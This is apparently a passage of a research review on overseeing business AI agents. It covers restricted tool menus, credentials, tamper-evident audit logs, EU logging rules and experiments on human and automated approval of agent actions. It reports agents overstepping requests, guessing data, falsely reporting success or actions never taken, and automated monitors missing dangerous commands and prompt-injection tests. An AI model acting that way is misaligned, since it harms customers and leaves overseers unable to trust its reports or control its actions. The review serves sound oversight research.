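Sohail and Haider tested their typed actions on a test copy of a customer-management application, using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The agent attempted the same 25 tasks twice, first with all constraints on and then with three switched off: the filter that hides actions the user has no permission for, form validation, and the pause for a person to confirm sensitive steps. It completed 23 tasks in the first run and 17 in the second. It made no unsafe changes in the first run and two in the second, when it added a note to the wrong client's file and put incorrect data on another wrong record.

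In the second condition, which Sohail and Haider call "unconstrained", the agent still chose from the same menu, and the application's own permission checks still blocked three forbidden requests. The label therefore overstates the agent's freedom, and the test doesn't show how an agent with free access to the database would behave.

The difference came from a few kinds of task. For forbidden requests, completing the task means correctly refusing it.

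| Kind of task | Tasks | Completed with constraints | Completed without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous names | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Several linked steps | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Routine requests | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Forbidden requests, missing details, another team's records, unpublished actions | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The agent finished less work when it had fewer restrictions. For example, one ambiguous task was to update John's phone number when the records contained three Johns. With the constraints on, the software found three matches and made the agent ask which one the user meant. Without them, the agent picked one and reported success. The application's permission checks didn't prevent this, because the user was allowed to edit all three records.

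Clear error messages also helped, though more by saving effort than by increasing the number of tasks completed. When a user asked for a new client record for Acme without giving contact details, the validation software listed the missing email address and phone number, and the agent asked the user for them. Without validation, the agent got only a message that the request had failed, guessed the details, and succeeded on the third attempt. Both runs counted as completed, although a record based on guesses may not be what the user wanted.

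On tasks with linked steps, such as creating a client and then an invoice for that client, the agent without constraints sent all its requests in quick succession and failed every time. Sohail and Haider credit the pause for human confirmation with fixing this. But an invoice presumably needs an existing client, so software that waited for the first step to finish might have worked just as well.

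A person stepped in on 8 of the 25 tasks with the constraints on and on none with them off, so some of the improvement probably came from having somebody to ask. That matters to a company that wants its agent to work unattended. Ordinary work should need less help, though, because Sohail and Haider chose many of the tasks to cause trouble. On routine requests, the constraints added only about 1.5 seconds per action.

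Outcomes differed on six of the 25 tasks, and all six favoured the constraints. If the constraints made no difference, all six would fall on the same side only about 3% of the time, so the gain in completed tasks is probably real for this system and these tasks. The evidence for a safety benefit is much weaker. There were two unsafe changes without the constraints and none with them, a difference that could easily be luck. Even with no unsafe changes in 25 runs, the true rate could be up to about 11%.

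Sohail and Haider ran each task only once per condition. They argue that repetition would add nothing for controls such as the permission filter, because ordinary code enforces those whatever the model does. This is true if the code is correct, but a mistake in one of their own action definitions caused five failures in a row before they fixed it. Oswal and Cadeddu report that one of their components verified nothing for fifty days while its status showed it as ready.

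The test has other limits. Sohail and Haider designed many of the tasks to provoke the failures their system prevents, and they switched the three constraints off together, so nobody knows which one mattered most. Using a weak model may make the safety result more impressive, as they argue, but it also makes the gain in completed tasks a poorer guide to current agents, because a stronger model might have asked which John was meant without any help. The test is good evidence that agents can complete as many tasks with constraints as without them, but weak evidence about how much harm the constraints prevent.

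### The case for broad tools

Bechard and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They gave agents 729 tasks on three business platforms: ServiceNow, GitLab (for software development) and ERPNext (for things like invoices and stock). Some agents chose from a menu of ready-made tools. Others had a terminal, where they could type commands and send the platform any request it would accept. Across four leading models, the agents with menus completed 33% to 39% of tasks, while the agents with terminals completed 73% to 79%.

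Missing tools explain much of the gap. The 83 tools in the ServiceNow menu offered no way to do 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks. Even on tasks that the menus covered, agents using them completed only 52% to 60%, compared with 73% to 79% for agents with terminals. The agents using menus often failed because a tool left out a field that the task required. The terminal itself mattered little, since two of the models did about as well, and more cheaply, with a single general-purpose tool for sending requests.

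However, Bechard and colleagues used free, off-the-shelf menus of actions and deliberately didn't improve them, whereas Sohail and Haider wrote a handful of actions for their own application. The two results are compatible, because a menu can help an agent or severely limit it depending on how well it fits the work. Writing a good menu is realistic for a refund agent, whose job is narrow, but the menu may never be finished for an agent that is supposed to handle any task the IT department gives it.

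Bechard and colleagues conclude that a company should control what the agent's credential permits and not worry much about which commands it can type. On ServiceNow, 97% of one terminal agent's tool calls used the same command, which sends web requests. Permitting that command permits every request the credential allows, and if the company bans it, the agent can write a short script to do the same thing. Restricting the agent to a narrow menu of tools doesn't fully limit it either. On 12 ServiceNow tasks where the menu had no tool for the data, the agent used the tools it did have to create and run its own code on the server, which a narrower credential could have prevented. That code is harder to audit than the web request it replaced.

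This is a strong argument about the worst an agent can do, but it doesn't address the three Johns, because a credential that lets the agent edit client records also lets it edit the wrong client's record. For refunds, the retailer needs both a narrow credential to limit the damage and a validated form to catch refunds that the credential allows but the order doesn't justify.

The researchers acknowledge that no task involved anyone trying to trick the agent, and that they never evaluated the safeguards they recommend. They present their results as evidence about capability and cost, and say these don't establish that terminal agents are ready to work unsupervised on live systems. Their scoring checked only that the requested change existed at the end, so an agent that created two records when the task asked for one still passed. On the information-only tasks, agents with menus made unrequested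 changes in 2 of 466 runs, compared with 9 of 465 for agents with terminals. Both numbers are small, but the difference suggests that narrower tools offer some protection.

Good access control doesn't make an agent reliable. The terminal agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, completed 79% of ServiceNow tasks. Each type of task had ten versions with different records and details, and the agent got all ten right for only 41% of the types. A company that sets the credential's permissions perfectly will still need a way to catch the failures.

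### What the security agencies advise

CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, co-wrote the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance and announced it on 1 May 2026. Its advice on access closely resembles the task-limited arrangement. The agencies want every agent to have its own identity and keys and to be listed in a register, and they want systems to refuse unregistered agents. Credentials should expire when the job is finished. Companies should grant extra access only for the part of a task that needs it, then withdraw it immediately. A central service should check every request as it happens, and agents should never be able to change their own permissions.

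They also suggest asking whether the company needs an agent at all, since simplifying or dropping a repetitive process may be less risky than automating it.

The document is advice from experienced defenders, and it includes no measurements of how much harm these controls prevent or estimates of what they cost. The agencies wrote it for defence and critical infrastructure as well as ordinary business, which probably explains some of its strictness. They acknowledge that methods for testing the security of agents are still immature. The full set of controls looks easiest to justify for agents that move money or handle sensitive data, but the agencies also tell organisations to keep agents away from sensitive tasks for now. A company that follows all of the advice would therefore pay for the full set of controls while using agents only for lower-risk work.

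The agencies recommend starting with clearly defined, low-risk tasks, widening access and autonomy in phases, and being ready to reverse a step when something goes wrong. They do not tell companies to wait, and for most companies this advice would change which trial they run first. The controls could still delay a trial at a company that has no system for issuing short-lived credentials, because building one might cost more than the trial itself.

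Such a company doesn't yet have a finished official guide to build from. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, NIST asks how organisations should identify and control agents that act with little supervision, and proposes adapting the identity systems that companies already use. NIST plans to build a demonstration from commercially available products and turn the lessons into a practical guide, according to *Shaping the future of AI security* by the law firm Hogan Lovells. NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of the comments on the draft and invites more.

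## Audit trails: recording what agents did and on whose authority

Even a tightly limited agent will sometimes refund the wrong person. Suppose a customer calls the retailer on Thursday because her £40 refund for a kettle never arrived, and the payment system shows that it went to somebody else's card on Tuesday. Staff have to work out what happened, whether it happened to anyone else, and whether they can get the money back.

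The table uses invented details to show a record that would help them. Its fields resemble those in *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a proposed design for agent logs that follows each action from the model's request to the observed result.

| Question | Entry in the record | What staff can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent and model version acted? | Refund agent, release 2.4, with the model's version number | Whether Monday's update caused the mistake |
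| For whom? | Customer 3307, ticket 8812; Maya's team owns the agent | Whose request this was, and who is responsible for the agent |
| With what permission? | Standing permission for refunds up to £50, policy version 7, no approver needed | Whether the agent broke a rule or the rule was too loose |
| On what information? | Customer's message, which gives order 5513; record of order 5531 | Why the money went to the wrong person |
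| With what effect? | £40 to the card ending 4417, confirmed by the payment system at 14:02 | Whether the money left, and where it went |
| Can staff undo it? | Yes, until 18:00 on Tuesday | Whether there is still time to cancel |

With every row filled in, staff can see in about a minute that the customer wrote 5513 and the agent opened 5531. They can then search the other refunds that release 2.4 issued for the same kind of mismatch.

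The log should list the information the agent read, as *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends. A list of everything it could have opened would include every order in the shop. The details of the action matter just as much. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that a draft internet standard sets seven minimum fields for an agent's audit record but doesn't require details such as the recipient. A log could meet that minimum without showing who received the £40.

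### When an agent and an employee share a login

If the agent had logged in as Maya, the payment log would show only her name, so the retailer couldn't tell whether to retrain an employee or withdraw a software release. Maya couldn't prove that she hadn't issued the refund herself. Similar mistakes would also be harder to find, because a list of refunds under her name would mix hers with the agent's.

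If the harness keeps its own log, staff can reliably match its entries to the other system's when both record the same reference number for each action. Times alone may not be enough, because Maya might have issued a refund in the same minute as the agent.

Shared logins seem to be common. Stojan's *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (2026) quotes a research note in which 31% of organisations let agents operate under a person's identity, though the note combines vendor-sponsored surveys that used different methods.

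Giving an agent its own account doesn't always show who authorised its work. Reid and colleagues distinguish between finding the agent that caused an outcome and finding the person who authorised it. If forty employees share one agent, its account name doesn't show which of them assigned a task, so the log has to name the employee for each task. *AI-Auth* (2026), a draft from the IETF, an internet standards body, describes systems that pass the user's identity through each permission check and record it in the audit trail.

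Causes are also harder to trace when several agents handle a ticket. If one agent reads the message, another finds the order and a third makes the payment, the evidence may be spread across three logs. Even with a complete record, it can be hard to identify which step caused the harm, and sometimes the harm came from a combination of actions that were each reasonable.

### How a hash-linked log reveals tampering

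A company's administrators can usually edit its ordinary logs. Such logs are fine for finding bugs, but in a dispute the other side has only the company's word that nobody changed an entry. Oswal and Cadeddu built a system that makes such changes detectable.

Each log entry includes a hash of the entry before it. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a piece of text. Changing a single character gives a completely different hash, and nobody has a practical way to find another text with the same one.

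Suppose entry 101 records a £400 refund and has the fingerprint 7c1e (real ones are much longer). Entry 102 contains 7c1e, so its own fingerprint depends on entry 101, and so on through the log. If somebody later changes £400 to £40, entry 101's fingerprint becomes b92d, which doesn't match the 7c1e in entry 102. To hide the change, they would have to recompute every later entry.

A computer can recompute the log's entries quickly, so the system also signs each entry with a secret key that never leaves a separate key-management service. Someone who can edit the database but can't use the key can't produce valid signatures for the recomputed entries. A client can export the log and check it with an independent tool, without relying on Oswal and Cadeddu's company.

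They acknowledge that an operator with access to both the database and the signing service could still rewrite the whole history and sign it again, and the new version would pass every check. Only someone who had kept an earlier copy could detect the change. The retailer could therefore send its auditor the latest fingerprint every evening, because that short string depends on every entry before it.

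Signing can also slow the agent down. Each entry needs the fingerprint of the previous one, so refunds queue up if each has to wait for its signed entry. The system could instead sign entries slightly later, but somebody could then alter an entry undetected before the system signs it. Oswal and Cadeddu argue that a company should treat the choice of when to sign as a security decision, even though it looks like a performance one.

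### What an intact log leaves out

The checks show only that an entry hasn't changed since the system signed it, not that the entry was accurate at that point or that the action was right. Even if an attacker has tampered with one of the agent's components, the log can be accurate and show only permitted requests.

The checks also can't show that the log is complete. Oswal and Cadeddu warn that every entry in a set can pass even if other entries are missing. Their own export tool once got this wrong, and they changed it to report a set as complete only if it can establish that.

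To find missing entries, a company has to compare the log with a record the agent doesn't write. The retailer's payment provider keeps one. If the provider lists 600 refunds for a day and the agent's log lists 597, at least three refunds are missing from the log. Staff should also look for logged refunds with no matching payment, since agents sometimes report actions they never took. The comparison would still miss an unlogged refund issued as a store voucher, because vouchers don't go through the payment provider.

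In an example Zhao invented, a firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For emails with attachments, the firm's policy requires a person to approve the recipient and the attachment in advance, through a separate permission server. An auditor checks March's emails against the logs from the agent, the permission server and the mail gateway.

For one email, all three logs match. For another, the agent's log shows that a user clicked "confirm" in the chat window, but the permission server has no matching approval. The click doesn't count, because the policy requires an approval from the server that covers that recipient and attachment. If the server's log is complete, that email alone disproves the claim that every such email followed the policy. For a third email, the firm lost the server's log for the relevant hour, so nobody can tell whether a person approved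 it. To confirm the claim, the firm would need evidence on every email the agent sent with an attachment that month.

### The agent's own account of its reasons

Maya could ask the agent why it opened order 5531. It would probably give a fluent answer, but the model would be generating that answer on Thursday, not retrieving a record made on Tuesday. The reasoning it wrote while handling the ticket is better evidence, though Reid and colleagues consider it well established that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the strategy it follows. Maya can check with the payment provider where the £40 went, but she has no other system to check the agent's reasons against.

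Researchers disagree about whether to log an agent's reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers record it, including the plans the agent rejected and how the material it retrieved influenced its decisions. *Agent Flight Recorder* leaves it out because its form varies between models, it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and model providers may forbid customers to log it.

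Reid and colleagues still rate an agent's written reasoning as one of the best available tools for understanding its decisions. It makes sense to use it to find leads, such as a line where the agent miscopies the order number, and then check those leads against the record of actions.

A company can also test how accurately an agent reports its own work. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* describes a design in which the agent writes an account of its work while separate programs record its tool calls, commands and file changes. Another program then compares the two and scores the agent's account. This can reveal actions the agent invented or left out, but it can't verify the reasons the agent gave for them.

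### When checking afterwards can replace approval

Unlike approval, an audit happens after the action, so it can only help staff repair harm or prevent a repeat. Its advantage is that the customer doesn't have to wait.

An audit can replace approval if staff can undo the action and will notice a mistake in time. For example, staff can easily correct a wrong change of address until the courier collects the parcel. If the courier comes at 5 p.m., an audit the next morning is too late. The audit trail also has to include the old address, or staff may have nothing to restore. The retailer can reverse the deletion of a customer's record if it has a recent backup and knows how to restore it. An audit can't recover customer data that the agent has emailed to an outsider or a refund that has reached the wrong card.

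Auditing a sample of actions is a good way to find patterns but a poor way to catch individual mistakes. Suppose staff check 30 address changes a day and the agent gets 2% of them wrong. They have a 45% chance of finding at least one error on the first day and an 84% chance within three days. They can then use the log to find other customers with the same problem. If the agent gets only 0.1% wrong, they need about 23 days for an even chance of finding at least one error, and parcels will go to the wrong addresses in the meantime.

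A pilot can start by requiring staff to approve every address change an agent proposes, then switch to auditing changes afterwards once staff rarely reject one and have practised undoing them. Payments need approval or a strict cap for longer, no matter how good the log is.

### What the records cost

Storing the log is usually cheap. If the retailer's 600 daily tickets each involve a dozen calls and each entry takes up five kilobytes, the log grows by about 13 gigabytes a year, which fits on a memory stick. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) identifies the links showing which information led to which action as the most expensive part of a log to record and search at scale.

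Confidentiality is a harder problem. A full log holds the messages, addresses and payment details of everyone who has contacted the shop, so an attacker who can't get into the customer database might steal the log instead. The retailer can mask card numbers and restrict who sees what. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) suggests letting auditors see policy versions and credentials, while a customer sees only the actions that involve her. When an agent attempts an action that nobody has defined, Oswal and Cadeddu's system stores the names of the details, such as "recipient", but not their values, because nobody has decided which values are safe to keep.

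Masking too much makes the log less useful, since staff can't use it to restore an old address that has been masked. Deleting personal data is also awkward in a hash-linked log, because removing an entry breaks the chain. One solution is to keep personal details in a separate database and put only their hashes in the log, so that staff can delete the details without breaking the chain.

Somebody also has to read the log, and auditing 30 tickets a day at five minutes each takes two and a half hours. Search and summary tools can reduce that time, but the company should check that its reviewers can use the records. Reid and colleagues suggest giving reviewers a sample of finished tasks, asking them to reconstruct what happened, and measuring their speed and accuracy. Running this test during a pilot would reveal a missing field before the company needed it in a dispute.

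### Record-keeping under the EU AI Act

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires "high-risk" systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's online text. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* explains that, for most of these systems, the Article doesn't prescribe a format or particular fields. It requires only that the logs help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. But for remote biometric identification systems, it sets minimum contents for the logs.

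*Article 26*, also in the European Commission's text, requires companies that use high-risk systems to keep the automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws, especially on data protection, provide otherwise. They must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk as the Act defines it, and report serious incidents. Because the duty to keep logs covers only those under the company's control, a company whose supplier hosts the agent should arrange access to the logs in its contract.

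These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems connected with the regulated products in Annex I.

Systems on the market or in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly from then on, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Agents could soon lose the exemption if replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change.

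Annex III doesn't list customer refunds, so the retailer's agent would probably not be high-risk, and the retailer has little reason to delay a trial because of these logging duties. Either way, EU data protection law already applies to any EU customers' personal data in the logs.

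## Experiments on human approval and automated review

Human approval protects the retailer only if the reviewer refuses bad requests. The earlier review calculations assumed that reviewers catch half of all wrong actions. In experiments published in 2026, the share ranged from 14% to 76%, and much of the difference came from how the researchers set up the task.

### One dangerous command among many

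Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports by far the largest of these experiments. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, can ask its user to approve each command. In auto mode, a second model reviews the commands instead.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt had changed, so approving it did no harm.

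The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The published totals also show how often the two agreed:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Human approval would have added very little to automated review in this experiment. Requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. If the testers and auto mode had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. They caught six, so the commands that auto mode missed were probably harder for people to catch too.

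The testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This fits with reviewers getting tired, but fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, because the testers let five out of six dangerous commands through even early on. Turan's simulated reviewer caught everything while fresh and never fell below 20%, so the real testers started below the simulation's worst case. Some of the decline may not be due to fatigue, since people who click quickly see more prompts, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random moment.

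If reviewers at the retailer's American branch catch 13.6% of errors instead of half, the $800 threshold for a review rises to about $2,900. If they catch 5%, it rises to $8,000.

### Would people do better at work?

The testers had nothing of their own at stake. A developer who approves the wrong deletion at work may lose a week's code, but a tester could reasonably assume that nothing in the study environment mattered. Knowing about the evaluation could have made testers more careful or convinced them that the researchers had made everything safe.

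However, low stakes can't explain the whole result. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a simulation in which people also had nothing to lose, yet they did much better. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these unrequested actions.

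Yan's participants had no other work to do, and they read plain descriptions instead of commands. More than a third of the actions they saw also deserved a refusal, whereas Anthropic's testers saw a single planted command, in some cases after dozens of ordinary ones. People probably look harder when they keep finding problems, so reviewers at a retailer whose agent is wrong once in 200 actions are likely to behave more like Anthropic's testers. Staff who know the shop may still do better than either group.

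Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode blocked during the study. Its comparison therefore doesn't show how often either one let harmless commands through, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It sells Claude Code, commissioned the study and published it while announcing that auto mode would become the default for most plans. Its article doesn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't tell whether they happened to suit the automated reviewer. A different set could easily change the 89% figure, but a fair set of clearly dangerous commands seems unlikely to close the gap of 75 percentage points, at least for testers working under the same conditions.

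The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts the main finding that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't keep anyone safe. But in a blog post that shares Anthropic's title, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, he points out that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

Willison worries more about prompt injection. Anthropic had commissioned a separate test from Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. But even without auto mode, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average against the latest Claude models, so the models' own resistance accounts for most of the result. Ten attempts at the same scenario also provide much less information than ten different scenarios. If each scenario counts once, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about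 4% on the share of similar scenarios that would succeed.

Willison wants more independent confirmation and would prefer to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Restricting access would protect a company even when the reviewer makes a mistake, but it usually also limits what the agents can do.

### How automated review decides, and how often it is wrong

Auto mode's reviewer checks whether the user authorised an action, which is stricter than checking whether the action would help. Suppose a manager tells the retailer's agent to sort out J. Patel's complaint about a late parcel. That request clearly covers looking up the order, but it doesn't cover merging two customer records, even if the agent thinks a duplicate record caused the delay.

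The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that they can't mislead the reviewer. Low-risk actions, such as reading files, skip the review. For the rest, a fast check flags anything doubtful, and a slower one reasons about the flagged actions before deciding whether to block them.

In tests that Anthropic published in March 2026, this process blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from employees' real work. The fast check alone would have blocked 8.5%. At 0.4%, a task with 50 harmless actions would have an 18% chance of at least one mistaken block if the errors were independent. After a block, the agent usually tries another approach, so the mistake causes a short delay. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system asks a person.

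Missed actions can do far more harm. The process missed about nine of 52 real overeager actions (17%). The sample is small, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 30%. It also includes only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged later, so it leaves out those that nobody noticed, which may be the hardest to catch.

In most of the misses the engineers examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. At the retailer, a reviewer might treat a manager's approval of one record deletion as permission for the next ten. The engineers tried changing the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

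Suppose one in a thousand of the agent's actions is harmful. Out of 10,000 actions, the automated reviewer would stop about eight of the ten harmful ones and 40 harmless ones, so five out of six blocks would be mistakes. The reviewer is still well worth using if the agent can simply try again, but less so if each block leaves a customer waiting for a member of staff.

OpenAI has a similar reviewer for its coding agent, Codex. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that out of a typical 10,000 actions inside the company, 9,280 stay within a sandbox. The reviewer checks the other 720 and rejects seven. In a test on artificial examples, it caught 90.3% of overeager actions. It approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox, so it rarely interrupts, but the approval rate doesn't measure whether its decisions were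 right. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating the reviewer as a guarantee of security.

Outside researchers have since found further failures in automated review, as Yan notes. Anthropic has improved its reviewer with help from the safety company Apollo Research, reducing the share of missed attacks in a deliberately hostile test from 12% to 7%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. According to the March article, auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already checks every action carefully. Auto mode was meant for users who would otherwise have no checks, or whose tasks don't justify the time careful approval takes.

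### When the decision comes back to a person

Some designs let an automated reviewer approve the easy cases and send the doubtful ones to a person. Yan tested this on a second group. The reviewer correctly sent participants all seven actions that exceeded the user's request, along with three that the task required. Participants approved those seven 46% of the time. Their screen described each action neutrally and didn't say that it exceeded the request, so a clearer warning might have helped. The design reduced the number of prompts from 18 to 10, but it still relied on the person to reject the actions that went too far.

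A third group wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves during the simulated day. They approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

This group blocked only 40% of overreach overall, about 20 percentage points less than the people who had to approve every action, yet they felt just as much in control. Choosing "never" for private data would have blocked two overreaching actions without interfering with the task, but only 10 of 35 people did so. Their reluctance was understandable, because they didn't know which requests would come later.

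Yan's categories were broad, and each group had only 34 to 44 people. The groups also differed in several ways at once, so the study can't show why people approved more after writing rules. Even so, a manager who is asked to approve an agent's action may decide badly. A company can avoid relying on that decision by setting a rule beforehand, such as blocking every refund above £30.

### A test of four approval screens

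Sometimes the reviewer can't make a good decision because the screen doesn't show the problem. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who wants an agent to send an auditor the total of some invoices, but none of the individual entries. The agent copies the entries into a report and asks to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks normal. Only the earlier copying step shows that sending the file would break the user's instruction.

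Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four approval screens. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16 seconds |
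| Exact details of the action | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instruction and a log in time order | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, plus a statement of their combined effect | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33 seconds |

The last screen showed the reviewer how the steps were connected. In the invoice example, it showed that the file contained individual entries and that the proposed action would send the file to the auditor. It didn't indicate whether this was allowed.

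This screen more than halved unsafe approvals compared with the short description, but approvals of legitimate requests also fell slightly. Most of the benefit came from giving reviewers more facts. Stating the combined effect reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The volunteers decided about five seconds faster with this screen than with the log.

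The combined statement also failed to help when a violation depended on a chain of several steps, where a summary seemed most useful. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests of this kind with the combined statement, the same number as with the log. A single sentence may not be enough to explain such a chain, and Hossain and colleagues suggest showing it as a diagram or step by step. However, 30 decisions per screen may be too few to detect a real improvement.

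Whether the fullest screen is worth using depends on how common unsafe requests are. Suppose they make up 1% of 10,000 requests and reviewers behave as they did in the study. With the fullest screen, reviewers would stop about 31 more unsafe requests than with the short description, but they would also refuse about 580 more legitimate ones. Reviewing the retailer's 600 daily refunds would take five and a half hours instead of under three. The real figures could be better or worse, because reviewers who rarely see an unsafe request may pay less attention but may also refuse fewer legitimate ones.

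The software behind the screen can also block actions by comparing a record of the agent's earlier steps with the user's instruction. Hossain and colleagues tested this check separately, with two small language models as the agents. In 120 runs per agent with planted instructions, the check reduced the number of runs with unauthorised effects from 52 to 6 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other. With the check, each agent completed four fewer of the 120 harmless tasks.

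This gives a company another reason to keep a good audit trail, since the same record can help stop an action before it happens. But the record has to be complete. When the researchers removed part of it and the software blocked every uncertain case, the share of harmless tasks completed fell to 77%. The user study gave reviewers only correct statements, so it didn't test whether they would notice a wrong one.

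### Asking less often

If people make poor decisions when an agent constantly asks for approval, the agent could ask less often. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) compared checking only at the end of a task with checking at a few points along the way. Catching a mistake partway through leaves less work to redo. The 48 participants finished 13.5% faster on average with the intermediate checks, and 81% preferred them.

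The main experiment didn't include approval of every step, but participants in a preliminary study found approving each step tedious, and one said they would rather do the task themselves. The researchers chose the checkpoints to save time on work that people could repeat. That suits an agent preparing a spreadsheet, but a payment needs a check before it goes out, wherever it falls in the task.

A person can also approve the plan before the agent starts. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of supervision with 48 participants on live websites. Problematic actions were less common with the plan-based approaches, but these approaches helped people less with stopping such an action once it was visible than with preventing it. Claude Code's users seem to take plans more seriously than individual permission requests,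 since they reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests.

A display that helps people check an agent's work faster may not make them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the record that people read when checking an agent's answer. In the final test, 12 participants found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent's answer than people using the old display. The sample is too small to settle the question, but companies should measure their reviewers' accuracy as well as their speed.

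*From Delegation to Action Approval*, a 2026 study of how developers work with coding agents, sensibly recommends letting low-risk actions proceed, requiring approval for risky ones and forbidding some altogether. The experiments support this approach indirectly, but none tested it as a whole.

### Experts and important actions

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on expert reviewers. In the study, 36 people who knew Python supervised a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the automatic checks. Participants fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 such tasks. In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they still rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

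Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, though there were only seven people in the first group and six in the second. More experience with AI agents didn't help. Participants spent almost 11 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and about six on those where they didn't. A company can spend that long on each of a few important changes, but not on each of hundreds of refunds a day.

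Feedback may help too. Participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had performed. They had also had more practice by then, so the improvement may not be due to feedback alone.

These experiments are strong evidence against relying on step-by-step approval for long runs of routine actions. People can catch many bad requests when they have time and the right information, but an approval button doesn't provide either. A pilot program in which staff approve every refund may therefore be less safe than it looks.

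No experiment here tested experts reviewing a few important actions in systems they know and would have to repair. An experienced finance manager who approves five supplier payments a week has more knowledge, time and reason to care than Anthropic's testers had. The manager might catch nearly every mistake, or might trust a familiar supplier's name and miss a changed account number. We can't tell which from Anthropic's 13.6% or from the better results in the smaller studies.

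A company can test this by planting false requests, as Reid and colleagues recommend, with a safeguard that prevents them from running. But important actions are rare. At one planted payment a week, collecting 20 results would take almost five months, and the estimate would still be rough. Planting requests more often would be faster, but the manager would soon learn to expect them.

Anthropic's Claude Code team looks for the least human review time that doesn't increase incidents or the number of changes it has to undo, according to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026). This method measures results in real work, but it needs enough changes to detect a rise in problems, and a team that makes five payments a week won't have enough data.

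## Usage data from deployed agents

Usage logs come from real work, so they show better than experiments do how much freedom people allow agents. However, a record that someone approved an action doesn't show whether approving it was wise.

### A million tool calls

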